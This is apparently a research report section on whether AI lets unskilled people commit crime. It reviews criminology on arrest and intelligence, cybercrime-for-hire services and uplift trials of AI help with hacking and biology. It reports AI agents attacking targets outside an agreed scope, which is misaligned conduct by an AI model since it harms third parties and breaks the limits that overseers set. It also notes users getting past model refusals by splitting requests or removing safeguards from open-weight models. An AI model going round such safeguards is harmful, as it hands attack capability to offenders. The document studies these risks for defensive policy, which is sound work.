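Differential detection is the hypothesis that less intelligent offenders are overrepresented in crime records because the police catch them more often. If it is true, studies of prisoners understate how many intelligent offenders there are.

Suppose 1,000 people commit fraud, half of them able and half less able, and the police catch 10% of the able ones and 30% of the others. The prisons then hold 50 able fraudsters and 150 less able ones. Someone who tested the prisoners would conclude that a quarter of fraudsters are able, when the true share is half. This would weaken premise 1, because sophisticated crime would already involve more capable people than the records suggest, and AI would have less of a gap to fill.

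Studying only successful offenders causes the opposite error. Berrebi earlier found that 55% of the Palestinian suicide bombers whose education he could trace had at least some higher education, but his data left out attackers who failed. Benmelech and Berrebi included the failures and found 18%. They warn that the two studies also cover different years, which may explain part of the drop.

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, compared 13-year-old delinquents in Dunedin, New Zealand, who had a police record with those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored lower than children who had not offended. At that age, at least, the low scores of known delinquents were not just a result of less intelligent delinquents being caught more often.

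Comparing correlations across studies is less informative. *Intelligence and Crime* reports that among 257 San Diego students, IQ had a correlation of −0.16 with serious offences they admitted to and −0.08 with minor ones. It also describes a study of recorded crime that found a correlation of −0.20 to −0.25. The correlation could be stronger for recorded crime because offenders with lower IQs are caught more often, or because the two studies covered different people.

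In *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018) reached a different conclusion from Moffitt and Silva. In Add Health, a US survey that has followed teenagers into adulthood, they found that people with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest for their crimes. Oleson also found fewer convictions per offence among people with very high IQs, although he recruited an unusual group.

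Age may account for some of the disagreement. Thirteen-year-olds have had little time to build a police record, and few plan how to avoid one. Boccio and colleagues also looked specifically at verbal ability, which could help someone talk their way out of trouble when the police stop them.

Yun and Lee (2013), in *IQ and Delinquency*, also used Add Health but compared only persistent delinquents, so that someone who stole once was not compared with someone who stole for years. They tested whether the effect of verbal IQ on arrest depends on how disadvantaged the offender's neighbourhood is. Intelligence may do little to help a teenager on a heavily policed street avoid arrest, for example.

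A more basic problem is that clever and less clever offenders may commit different crimes. In *Examining the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Arrest*, Altikriti (2023) analysed 3,605 people from Add Health and 1,354 from Pathways, a study of serious young offenders. People with higher IQs tended to commit fewer aggressive offences, which led to fewer arrests, but more property offences, which led to more arrests. Combining all offences into one measure obscured these indirect effects because they partly cancelled out.

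This makes the simpler tests hard to interpret. Two teenagers might each admit to ten offences, where one has hit ten people who know his name and the other has stolen from ten parked cars. If the second has fewer arrests, that may have nothing to do with intelligence. A study that counts offences without separating them by type could mistake a difference in the crimes committed for a difference in the ability to avoid arrest.

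Differential detection therefore has some support, but nobody has shown that the effect is large. The three newer studies all draw on Add Health, and all of these tests mostly concern young people committing ordinary offences. Someone who breaks into a company's network from another country has no witnesses to name them, as a teenager who starts a fight often does. Skill could matter much more for avoiding arrest in that kind of crime, but these studies can't confirm it.

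### Pay-off per crime and the risk of arrest

Ouellet and Bouchard used how much an offender earned per crime as a sign of competence, reasoning that each crime is another chance of getting caught. They did not measure intelligence. The 172 men in their sample, taken from the Quebec survey, made about $245 per crime.

The men were less likely to be arrested in months when they earned more per crime. Men who generally earned more per crime were also less likely to be arrested than the others. A high-school diploma did not directly reduce the risk of arrest, but men who had one tended to earn more per crime, so it may have reduced the risk indirectly.

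Earnings per crime are a rough guide to skill. The organiser of a drug shipment earns more than the courier and faces less risk, but he may have got the position through family connections rather than skill. Ouellet and Bouchard accept that something they did not measure could explain the whole association. They also asked each man for his average earnings from each type of crime, so some of the monthly change in his earnings per crime may only reflect a switch between types.

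Men with low self-control had a higher risk of arrest in the study's first models, but not after the models accounted for the types of crime they committed. Together with Morselli and Tremblay's result, this suggests that recklessness may bring in both more money and more police attention.

Even the competent offenders were eventually arrested. In the simplest model, the risk of arrest rose by 4.3% with each additional month of criminal activity, which compounds to about 66% over a year. The increase is probably smaller for offenders in general, because every man in the sample ended up in prison.

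### Which advantages come with rented help

The studies cited here are all of people who had their own skills, so any conclusions below about offenders who rent skill from an AI are inferences.

The skills that Campaniello and colleagues think mobsters learned at school are the easiest to rent. A language model can calculate the return on a loan, plan a supply chain or write a convincing business letter. Since schooling seems to pay best in crimes such as fraud and embezzlement, access to these skills is the strongest reason to think rented skill would raise criminal income. The 16% return is a poor guide to the size of the increase, because competition among newcomers could reduce it.

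If competence mainly multiplies what offenders get from their contacts, as McCarthy and Hagan found, rented competence will help established offenders more than newcomers. Suppose an AI doubles the income of everyone who uses it. An offender at the Quebec median would go from $52,000 a year to $104,000, while one who works alone and makes $1,000 would go to $2,000, and few people would start a criminal career for an extra $1,000.

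But the Quebec loners may be a bad model for online crime. Someone who persuades a victim to transfer money can do more of the work alone than a burglar, who needs a buyer for stolen jewellery. Contacts also had no clear effect on income among the Quebec thieves and fraudsters. Contacts would still matter when a crime needs another person, for example to receive the stolen money.

A chatbot could take over part of a mentor's role, since it can explain a technique at any hour. But it can't vouch for the user, and it has only the user's account of a prospective partner, so the user still has to judge whether that partner is honest, frightened or working for the police.

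An offender who rents an AI agent needs less patience, since the agent can keep working on its own. But the offender still decides when to act and when to stop. One who needs money by Friday may ignore advice to wait, and one whose first three frauds succeeded may resist warnings that the risk of arrest grows with time.

Discretion seems the hardest skill to rent. An AI system can tell its user not to boast or buy an expensive car, but it can't stop him. People who are intelligent themselves may also have more restraint, which someone who rents intelligence would not gain. *Inhibition deficits of serious delinquent boys of low intelligence* reports that serious delinquent boys are all impulsive, but that those with higher IQs seem to have better cognitive control.

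Rented skill may also make people overconfident. Ouellet and Bouchard cite research on two groups of young offenders in which those who thought they were less likely than others to be arrested were more likely to be arrested. Someone who has learned a crime slowly has usually seen a few plans fail. A beginner with a fluent AI assistant may lack that experience and be unable to tell a safe plan from one that only sounds safe.

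For these reasons, rented skill will probably raise an offender's income more than his chances of avoiding arrest. Some beginners might succeed at a fraud that was previously beyond them, then give themselves away by how they spend the money or whom they tell.

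## How offenders rented skill before AI

Criminals could hire technical skill long before AI companies offered any. Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools, access and support to customers who could not produce them. It is the closest precedent for renting intelligence from an AI company. A great many people bought services that carried out the whole crime, and most of these buyers were apparently young and unskilled. Many customers earned nothing from services that covered only one step.

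### From hobbyists to customer support

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes how the cybercrime trade developed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into company and government networks. The web brought in more people, including beginners who ran other people's tools without really understanding them. The tools were hard to use, so a second market developed for help configuring them. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and rent out access, with support included.

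These stages roughly match the three grades of AI help. A tool's manual gave a beginner information, customer support gave him guidance, and a complete service took over the execution.

Renting also let offenders divide a crime among specialists. Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's files and demand money for them, and the work often splits like this:

- An access seller breaks into the network and sells the way in.
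- A developer writes the software that locks the files and runs the website for threatening victims.
- An affiliate rents the software, carries out the attack and shares the proceeds with the developer.
- A launderer turns the ransom, usually cryptocurrency, into money the others can spend.

Laundering alone can be a large business. Investigators suspect that one service, AudiA6, laundered more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025, according to *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline*, a notice from FDIC OIG, a US banking watchdog.

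Specialisation reduces what each offender has to know, but he has to rely on more strangers, so his capability depends less on knowledge and more on criminal contacts. An extortionist who rents skills no longer needs to be able to do everything alone, but he does need a developer whose software works and a launderer who won't keep the money.

### Attack-for-hire sites

The cheapest services, which their users call booters, knock websites and home internet connections offline. A booter floods its target with so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. This is called a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack. A common method is to send small requests to badly configured servers while forging the victim's address as the sender's, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim.

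The customer doesn't need to know any of this. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that subscriptions start at a few dollars, and unlimited use costs around $20 a month. An attack typically lasts five to ten minutes. It is often too weak to shut down a major website, but strong enough to shut down a home connection or an unprotected server.

Police believe most booter users are minors, though this is based on their judgement rather than a survey. Vu and colleagues give examples that fit this view, such as teenagers disrupting online exams and players knocking opponents out of games. Many users also wrongly think using a booter is legal.

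Attack-for-hire services have many customers. Paganini (2026) reports in *Operation PowerOFF* that in April 2026 an international police campaign of that name took down 53 web domains belonging to services with more than 75,000 users. Police also obtained databases with more than three million user accounts, but that number overstates the count of offenders because one person can open several accounts and some people never launch an attack. Still, even 75,000 is far more people than could plausibly have built such a service themselves.

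Most booter customers do little harm individually, but booters are responsible for hundreds of thousands of attacks a year, so the total harm is not small. NETSCOUT, a network security company, found that many of the sites closed in December 2022 ran hundreds of attacks a day and that the largest averaged thousands.

Vu and colleagues cite research in which many booter operators had started out as customers. A cheap service can therefore lead customers into more serious offending, as well as substitute for the skill that such offending requires. It is unclear how many customers become operators, but it can only be a tiny share because customers far outnumber operators.

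#### What happened when police closed them

Police takedowns are close to an experiment because they suddenly make the rented skill harder to get. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter sites. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (*DDoS Hide & Seek*, 2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looks like. They found only a temporary drop in attacks, and one site was soon running again under a new address.

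Vu and colleagues studied a much bigger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating, and police took 13 more domains in May 2023. The researchers combined data on visits to the seized sites, discussions on criminal forums and millions of attack records.

| Outcome | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Seized sites that returned | Over half | All |
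| Median time to return | One day | Two days |
| Effect on worldwide attacks | Down 20–40% | Minimal |

The sites that came back under new addresses lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, but the effect on worldwide attacks lasted about six weeks at most. Some customers may have moved to other booters, or the ones who gave up may never have attacked much.

Warnings may work better than seizures on this kind of customer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished soon after the adverts ended, and similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

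Someone who can be put off by an advert probably had a weak motive to begin with. This suggests that convenience draws in people who would not have gone to much trouble to offend, and who may stop when offending becomes a little riskier or more awkward. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by the Cambridge researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers and gamers.

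### LabHost

LabHost rented out the tools for a more profitable crime, phishing. It supplied fake websites that tricked people into entering passwords and bank details. London's Metropolitan Police led the operation that closed it in April 2024. The force said LabHost had started in 2021 and had 2,000 registered users paying a monthly fee by the beginning of 2024. Europol counted about 10,000 users worldwide.

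A LabHost customer chose a copy of a bank's, postal service's or other organisation's website, or ordered a new one. LabHost hosted the copy and collected whatever victims typed in. Its software also let the customer manage the attack while the victim was still on the page, which could capture the one-time codes that banks send to confirm a login. A tutorial walked beginners through the process. Membership that allowed attacks on victims in any country cost £200 to £300 a month.

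Customers created more than 40,000 fraudulent sites and collected 480,000 card numbers, 64,000 PINs and over a million passwords. The Metropolitan Police identified nearly 70,000 victims in the UK alone.

LabHost took in just under £1 million. At £250 a month, that would pay for about 4,000 months of membership, or two months for each of the 2,000 registered users. This average is rough, because cheaper memberships would raise it and former customers would lower it, but few people seem to have used LabHost for long. The stolen card numbers come to 240 per registered user, or 48 if Europol's count of users is more accurate. Most customers presumably had plenty of stolen data, but they still had to turn it into money.

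Less is known about LabHost's customers than about those of booters. The price would have deterred many schoolchildren, and the tutorial suggests that LabHost expected customers who could not build a convincing fake bank site on their own.

### Ransomware affiliates

Ransomware brings in far more money per crime than booters or phishing kits, but it requires more from the customer. LockBit, for several years the most active ransomware service, extorted over $120 million after it appeared in September 2019. Its operators maintained the malicious software and the servers, while its customers, known as affiliates, had to find the victims and kept 60% to 80% of any ransom (Krebs on Security, 2024).

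In February 2024, police from ten countries disrupted LockBit, then the most successful ransomware service, and captured the system its affiliates used to run attacks. The National Crime Agency later reported that 148 of the 194 affiliates had built an attack and 119 had negotiated with a victim, but 39 of those 119 appeared never to have received a ransom. That leaves 80 affiliates, or 41%, who seem to have received any money, while the other 114 had paid to join and apparently earned nothing.

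Ransomware itself was relatively cheap to rent. Trend Micro's *B2B Extortion?* describes an early rental scheme, CryptoLocker Service, that charged $50 and a tenth of the proceeds and accepted customers without technical knowledge. Infosecurity Magazine's *VanHelsingRaaS Expands Rapidly in Cybercrime Market* describes a service launched in March 2025 that let reputable affiliates join for free but asked newcomers for a $5,000 deposit. Halcyon's *KillSec Offers RaaS Platform with DDoS and Data Stealer Tools for $250* (2024) reports that KillSec, which launched its service in June 2024, charged $250 and a 12% commission.

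| Service | Cost of joining | Affiliate's share of a ransom |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoLocker Service | $50 | 90% |
| KillSec | $250 | 88% |
| VanHelsing | $5,000 deposit for newcomers, free for the reputable | 80% |
| LockBit | Not given by Krebs on Security | 60–80% |

Buyers could also avoid the affiliate system. The security company Sophos found 19 cheap, crude ransomware programs on sale between June 2023 and April 2024. *New Junk Gun Ransomware Disrupts Ransomware-as-a-Service Racket* (Sophos, 2024) describes them as an attempt to undercut the big services. If only a lack of software had kept people out of ransomware, these low prices would have let almost anyone in.

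### KillSec

KillSec, a ransomware group whose alleged leader is 16, is the most recent indication of how far such services had lowered the barrier. On 30 September 2026, police searched eight homes in Spain, Greece, Romania and the United Kingdom, arrested three people and took over the group's website and servers. In *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*, Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, links the group to almost 1,000 attacks worldwide and describes the 16-year-old as its main operator.

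Police arrested the alleged leader, a 16-year-old Romanian national, in Alicante. Two of the other suspects are in their twenties, and the fourth, a developer whom police had identified but not arrested, turned 18 in August, according to The Straits Times' *Spanish police arrest 16-year old leader of hacker group in Europe-wide probe* (2026). No court has convicted any of them.

KillSec's method was fairly simple. According to Europol, the group "exploited software vulnerabilities and poorly secured access points, particularly to cloud storage". It copied victims' files, sent samples as proof and threatened to publish the rest. Eurojust said some victims paid substantial ransoms (Markovic, 2026, *16-year-old suspected leader of KillSec ransomware group arrested*).

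About 500 of the attacks succeeded, though that number could change as police examine the seized equipment. Group-IB, a security company that helped with the operation, counted 274 victims that KillSec had named publicly (Muncaster, 2026, *Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures*). Some of the difference may be victims who paid before the group named them.

Many of the sums were modest. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, a tracker run by another security company, lists 19 amounts for KillSec, from €1,500 to $100,000, with a median of $10,000. An affiliate who collected $10,000 would keep $8,800, or $8,550 after the joining fee. At LockBit's rates, he would have kept $6,000 to $8,000 of the same ransom.

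The 16-year-old is suspected of supplying ransomware skill to others, not renting it himself, so the case does not prove that children can now run ransomware gangs because skill has become so cheap. *16-year-old boy arrested for masterminding KillSec ransomware group* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the teenagers "clearly possess expert technical skills", though he seems to be inferring this from the news. If many unskilled people were involved, they would be among the affiliates. *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026) cites Halcyon's assessment that KillSec's control panel let criminals with limited technical skills carry out attacks.

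KillSec offered its $250 service to "trusted individuals" rather than to anyone who could pay, and Group-IB says that a small core team approved each version of the software before an affiliate could use it.

Investigators found that KillSec members used AI to help maintain the group's infrastructure and look for targets, according to *Главарю — 16. Разработчику — 18. Атак — тысяча. Европол разгромил банду вымогателей KillSec* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. A growing gang would want to hand over those chores anyway, and the finding doesn't establish that AI enabled anyone in KillSec to commit crimes they otherwise couldn't have.

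### What still kept people out

Although the tools were cheap, many people with a motive stayed away, or joined in and earned nothing. This was largely because the services left the hardest parts to the customer.

**Cheating.** A criminal who pays for a stolen card that doesn't work can't complain to the police. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), by the Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, argues that this drives good merchandise off open criminal markets. Cheats are common there, so buyers expect to lose money on some deals and won't pay much for anything. Sellers with good merchandise then prefer to deal with people they know, which leaves the open market with beginners, the cheats who live off them, and goods that are hard to turn into money. On this view, a newcomer without contacts gets the worst of what is for sale. VanHelsing's deposit for new affiliates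 fits this pattern, since strangers had to pay for the trust that established criminals already had.

A newcomer also can't tell a real criminal service from a police operation. Before the 2022 booter takedown, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters, let customers register, and then warned them. Police had gone further in earlier cases, according to Vu and colleagues. When police closed the drug market AlphaBay, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, which Dutch police were already monitoring. The FBI once ran the servers of DarkMarket, a forum for card fraudsters, from its Pittsburgh offices.

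Someone has to do the dull work of keeping servers running, answering customers and replacing whatever the police or internet companies shut down. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the booters*, describe the people who manage booter servers as having mid-level technical skills and doing tedious, low-status work. They recommend that police target these managers, presumably because few people want the job. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes administration, customer management and cash-out as a major obstacle to the growth of criminal businesses.

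Cashing out, or turning stolen data or funds into spendable money, may be what limits offenders most. In *Is Everything We Know about Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Florêncio and Herley argue that a thief with a bank password can't send the money to himself, because the bank can trace the transfer and often reverse it. He needs a money mule, someone who receives the money in their own account and passes it on in a form the bank can't recall. Mules are scarce and usually last for only a few transfers. If thieves have 1,000 stolen passwords but mules for only 20, another 1,000 passwords add nothing to their income. The shortage of mules would also explain why card numbers and passwords sell for a tiny fraction of what is in the accounts.

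**Competition for victims.** Herley and Florêncio's *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) compares phishing to an overfished sea. If people lose $1 million a month to phishing however many phishers there are, a hundred phishers will make an average of $10,000 each. If a cheap kit then lets anyone join, and $1,000 a month is enough to attract people, newcomers will keep arriving until there are 1,000 phishers making an average of $1,000 each. Ten times as many offenders will then be taking the same total from victims. In practice the total may even fall, as the public grows more suspicious and banks respond.

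The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the total amount phishers can steal is fixed. If a new tool lets them reach people who were previously safe, for example because they speak a language few criminals know, both the number of offenders and the losses can grow. But the argument still explains how a crime can become much easier without making most of the people who take it up richer.

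### Renting from an AI company instead

An offender who rents from a lawful AI company avoids some of these problems and meets new ones.

| | Criminal service | Lawful AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Price | From a few dollars (booters) to £300 a month (LabHost), or a share of the proceeds | From nothing to tens of dollars a month for a chatbot, more for heavy use of AI agents |
| Trust | The seller may cheat or work for the police | The company delivers what it sells |
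| Contacts needed | Few for a booter, some for ransomware | None |
| Range of tasks | One crime, or one step of it | Almost anything done on a computer |
| Refusals | Depend on who is asking | Depend mostly on what the user asks for |
| Records kept | Yes, and police have repeatedly seized them | Yes, under a company that police can approach openly |

The main difference between renting skill from criminals and renting it from an AI company is trust. Price matters less, because a month of booter attacks already costs about as much as a chatbot subscription. A beginner on a criminal forum may lose his money to the first seller he meets, whereas an AI company has good reason to keep its paying customers satisfied and will sell to him without an introduction or a reputation.

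The two kinds of seller also turn away different people. KillSec wanted reliable affiliates and did not object to extortion. An AI company will serve almost any stranger but trains its models to refuse to help with crime. An offender may get round this by asking only for the innocent-looking parts, such as a script that sorts files or a polite letter in German. That takes some understanding of how the crime breaks down into parts, which beginners lack, so refusals may hold them back more than professionals.

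Criminal services haven't given their customers much privacy either. Police took user databases from booters, and after LabHost closed, they messaged 800 of its users, telling each how much they had paid and which fake sites they had used. OCCRP's *International Operation Targets Notorious LockBit Ransomware Group* reports that authorities also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts in the LockBit operation. AI companies keep logs too, which can become evidence.

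Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, fit neither column. No company keeps records of their use, and users can often remove the refusals. A user has to set up the model himself or pay someone who has. If he pays, he may again be dealing with criminal sellers, some of whom are cheats or informants.

### What the precedent predicts

If AI follows the same course as earlier services, it will draw the most newcomers into offences that it can carry out from start to finish, that don't require cashing out, and that users barely think of as crimes. Booters met all three conditions, and harassment, sabotage of a rival's website and petty revenge would too. Most of these newcomers would be young, do little harm each and be fairly easy to deter.

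For crimes committed for money, the precedent suggests that many newcomers would try and most would fail, while a smaller group would do well. LockBit's affiliates had excellent software, but more than half seem to have earned nothing. An AI system that wrote equally good software would leave a newcomer in about the same position, unless it also helped him break in, negotiate and get paid.

In one respect, AI may do less for beginners than the old services did. LabHost sold a scheme that already worked, complete with fake bank pages and instructions, so its customers didn't have to devise one. A general AI system supplies ability but leaves the user to choose a crime, and an inexperienced user may choose badly. The "capability packaging" that *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* predicts could remove this disadvantage, but its customers would again be renting from criminals.

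AI may do more than earlier services in other respects. Those services passed skill from one person to another, so they needed someone who had it and would put up with the dull work of selling it. An AI agent could maintain servers and answer customers around the clock, removing a limit on suppliers. More suppliers would mean lower prices and quicker replacements after each takedown, even for customers who never use AI. KillSec's reported use of AI to support its infrastructure is a small example.

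An AI agent could also take over several trades at once. If an affiliate no longer needed an access seller or a developer, fewer people could cheat or inform on him, which would undo the old exchange of knowledge for contacts. He would still need a launderer, because banks and cryptocurrency exchanges check who is moving the money and an agent can't give him a clean identity.

Police would also have fewer places to intervene. The booter takedowns worked because the customers all depended on servers that the FBI could seize, though the effect lasted only about six weeks. A company can close an offender's account, but nobody can take back an open-weight model he has already downloaded.

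## What experiments show about AI help for unskilled attackers

Premise 4 is that AI can supply the ability motivated people lack. Researchers can test this for network intrusion by building a practice network and asking people to attack it. Chatbots from 2025 did not clearly help beginners complete a whole attack. By April 2026, an AI agent could carry out the same attacks in under an hour each, with almost no expert input.

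### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people who have AI with people who don't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and found difficulties at every stage of these studies.

Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without AI. If participants could choose, the most motivated and skilled might all choose AI, and researchers would mistake the effect of their talent for an effect of the AI.

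The control group should have whatever people would use without AI, mainly the internet. Otherwise the measured benefit of AI will include help that any search engine could have given. Search engines now answer many questions with AI themselves, so researchers need to keep those answers from the control group. In the trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the control group had to avoid features such as Google's AI Overview.

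Some studies also divide participants into skill tiers. Help that improves weak performers more than strong ones is called skill-levelling, and it would narrow the gap between amateurs and professionals. If the help mainly benefits strong performers, it would make existing offenders more productive without bringing in many new ones.

It also matters whether a study measures single steps or a whole attack. Someone who succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time will complete all ten only 11% of the time. AI could therefore improve people's results on several steps and still leave most of them unable to finish.

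### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave cybersecurity challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI.

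The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which players prove they have broken into a practice system by finding something hidden inside it. There were three complete attack chains of varying difficulty, covering network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates, regardless of participants' skill. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

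A trial of this size can't easily establish an 18-point gain, though a real gain that large would be important. Suppose 38% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 20% of 40 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from just below zero to almost 38 points. The evidence for skill-levelling is even weaker because it rests on the 13-point difference between two uncertain gains. With technical groups of the same size and similar completion rates, the margin of error on that difference would be about 28 points.

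The harder chains were uninformative for another reason. When nobody in either group finishes, the measured uplift is zero, even if AI helped people get much further than they would have alone.

AI seemed to help novices get further. Their gains were largest on the first questions in each chain, a pattern Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave beginners some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task.

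A hypothetical example shows how this can happen while the completion rate hardly changes. Suppose an attack has three easy steps followed by three hard ones, and a novice has a 50% chance of success at each easy step and a 20% chance at each hard one. One novice in a thousand will finish. If AI raises the chance at each easy step to 90%, the share of novices who reach the hard steps rises from 13% to 73%, but only about six in a thousand finish.

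Help with getting started could still affect who offends. A beginner who would have given up in the first hour may stay interested long enough to learn more, or to pay a criminal service for the steps he can't manage.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, although these differences were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, the finishers with AI were less able on average than those without it, and the true gain in speed could be larger.

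Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one question, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed people down, so the same models without safeguards might have helped somewhat more.

### RAND's retest with an agent

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs programs on the user's computer. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used models publicly available in April 2026. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person had to step in only when a program got stuck.

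| | Trial with people | Retest with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with AI chatbots | Claude Code |
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and earlier | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them all |
| Cost of AI | Not given | Under $20 for all the challenges together |

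The two results are compatible because the trial measured what people can do with advice, while the retest measured what happens when they hand over the whole task. A participant with a chatbot had to describe the problem, understand the reply, carry it out, notice whether it had worked and tell the chatbot what happened. A mistake at any step could end the attack. For example, a novice who doesn't understand an error message may not realise they should mention it.

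The agent could do all of this itself. It ran a program, read the result and tried something else if the program failed. The user made hardly any of the decisions, so their lack of knowledge mattered much less.

Better models probably explain some of the difference too. The retest changed both the model and how it was used, so comparing it with the trial can't show how much each contributed. Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence that the human can limit performance. In their biology trial, models working alone often did better than novices with AI help. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%.

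The retest also included no novices. The researchers kept their prompts simple, but they already knew that the challenges had solutions and what a solution looked like. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on another model's progress on the same system, so some of the costs may be slightly too low. A beginner would also have to install Claude Code. Sperisen and colleagues think this still puts off some non-technical users but will soon matter less, partly because a chatbot can help with the installation.

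Unskilled attackers used to have to get attack programs from someone more skilled, even for flaws that were already public. An AI agent can now write and run those programs on request. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that novices will be able to break into many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

### Whether beginners gain more than experts

Skilled attackers can use agents too. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into an organisation's network at its request to find and report weaknesses. They randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The researchers also had the agent attack the network on its own.

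| | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 65% | 15% | No |
| Actions against targets outside the agreed scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

More serious weaknesses earned more points. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI outscored the one without. The median score was more than four times higher with AI, but the highest score came from someone without it. Among trained testers, AI seems to have helped the ordinary ones more than the very best.

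On its own, the agent scored well by finding many weaknesses in the outer part of the network, but it never got past that part. Most of the testers who worked with it got further in. They intervened about 57 times each, and in nearly half of those interventions they told the agent what to do next. A beginner would presumably guide it less well.

This seems to conflict with RAND's retest, in which the agent needed hardly any help. But RAND's challenges had a defined goal, whereas Yu and colleagues set an open-ended task in which the attacker had to decide what to pursue. The studies also used different models. Human skill may therefore remain valuable on harder targets, at least until attackers can rent models that don't need it.

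The testers' agents also went beyond the agreed targets. Of the 20 people with AI, 15 tested at least one target outside the scope, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four people accounted for 87% of the AI group's 505 out-of-scope actions. A criminal has no agreed scope, but he might still care if his agent attacked a hospital instead of the furniture company he had chosen.

Results from a hacking competition suggest that AI helps experts more than beginners. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest with 36 challenges and 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, while the results for less skilled teams were weaker. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, reports an overall completion rate of 73.3% for teams with AI and 46% for teams without it, counting only teams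 that attempted a challenge. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and those that had prepared an agent may have been better organised than the rest, so the figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), Schachner and Wachter followed one beginner for almost a year. The beginner, one of the two researchers, used an AI agent on challenges from an Austrian competition, and they compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried the same competition. They concluded that the agent lowered the barrier to entry by giving her an overview and a structure to follow. This resembles the onboarding effect in RAND's trial, but one person's experience is weak evidence. She was also an unusual beginner, since she was studying computer science and had about six years of vocational experience in systems operation and engineering.

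In a biology study, Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of computer-based tasks, the longest allowing up to 13 hours, to test 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, and the rise in accuracy was closer to three and a half times. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, and 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. The gain vanished on one long task for which everyone received the key research paper, which suggests that AI helped on the other tasks mainly by finding the right information. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier biology trials that found no significant uplift,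 including one with eight people in a real laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' tasks all took place on a computer, which is a serious limitation for biology but much less of one for hacking.

Beginners can therefore gain a lot from AI, but it is uncertain whether they gain more than experts. That question may matter less once an agent can do the whole job. If the agent succeeds no matter who uses it, a beginner's chance of success rises from almost nothing to about the same as an expert's.

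### How quickly agents are improving

AISI measures how much hacking a model can do on its own. It estimates how long each of its test tasks would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the expert time for the longest tasks it completes with a given reliability, such as 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

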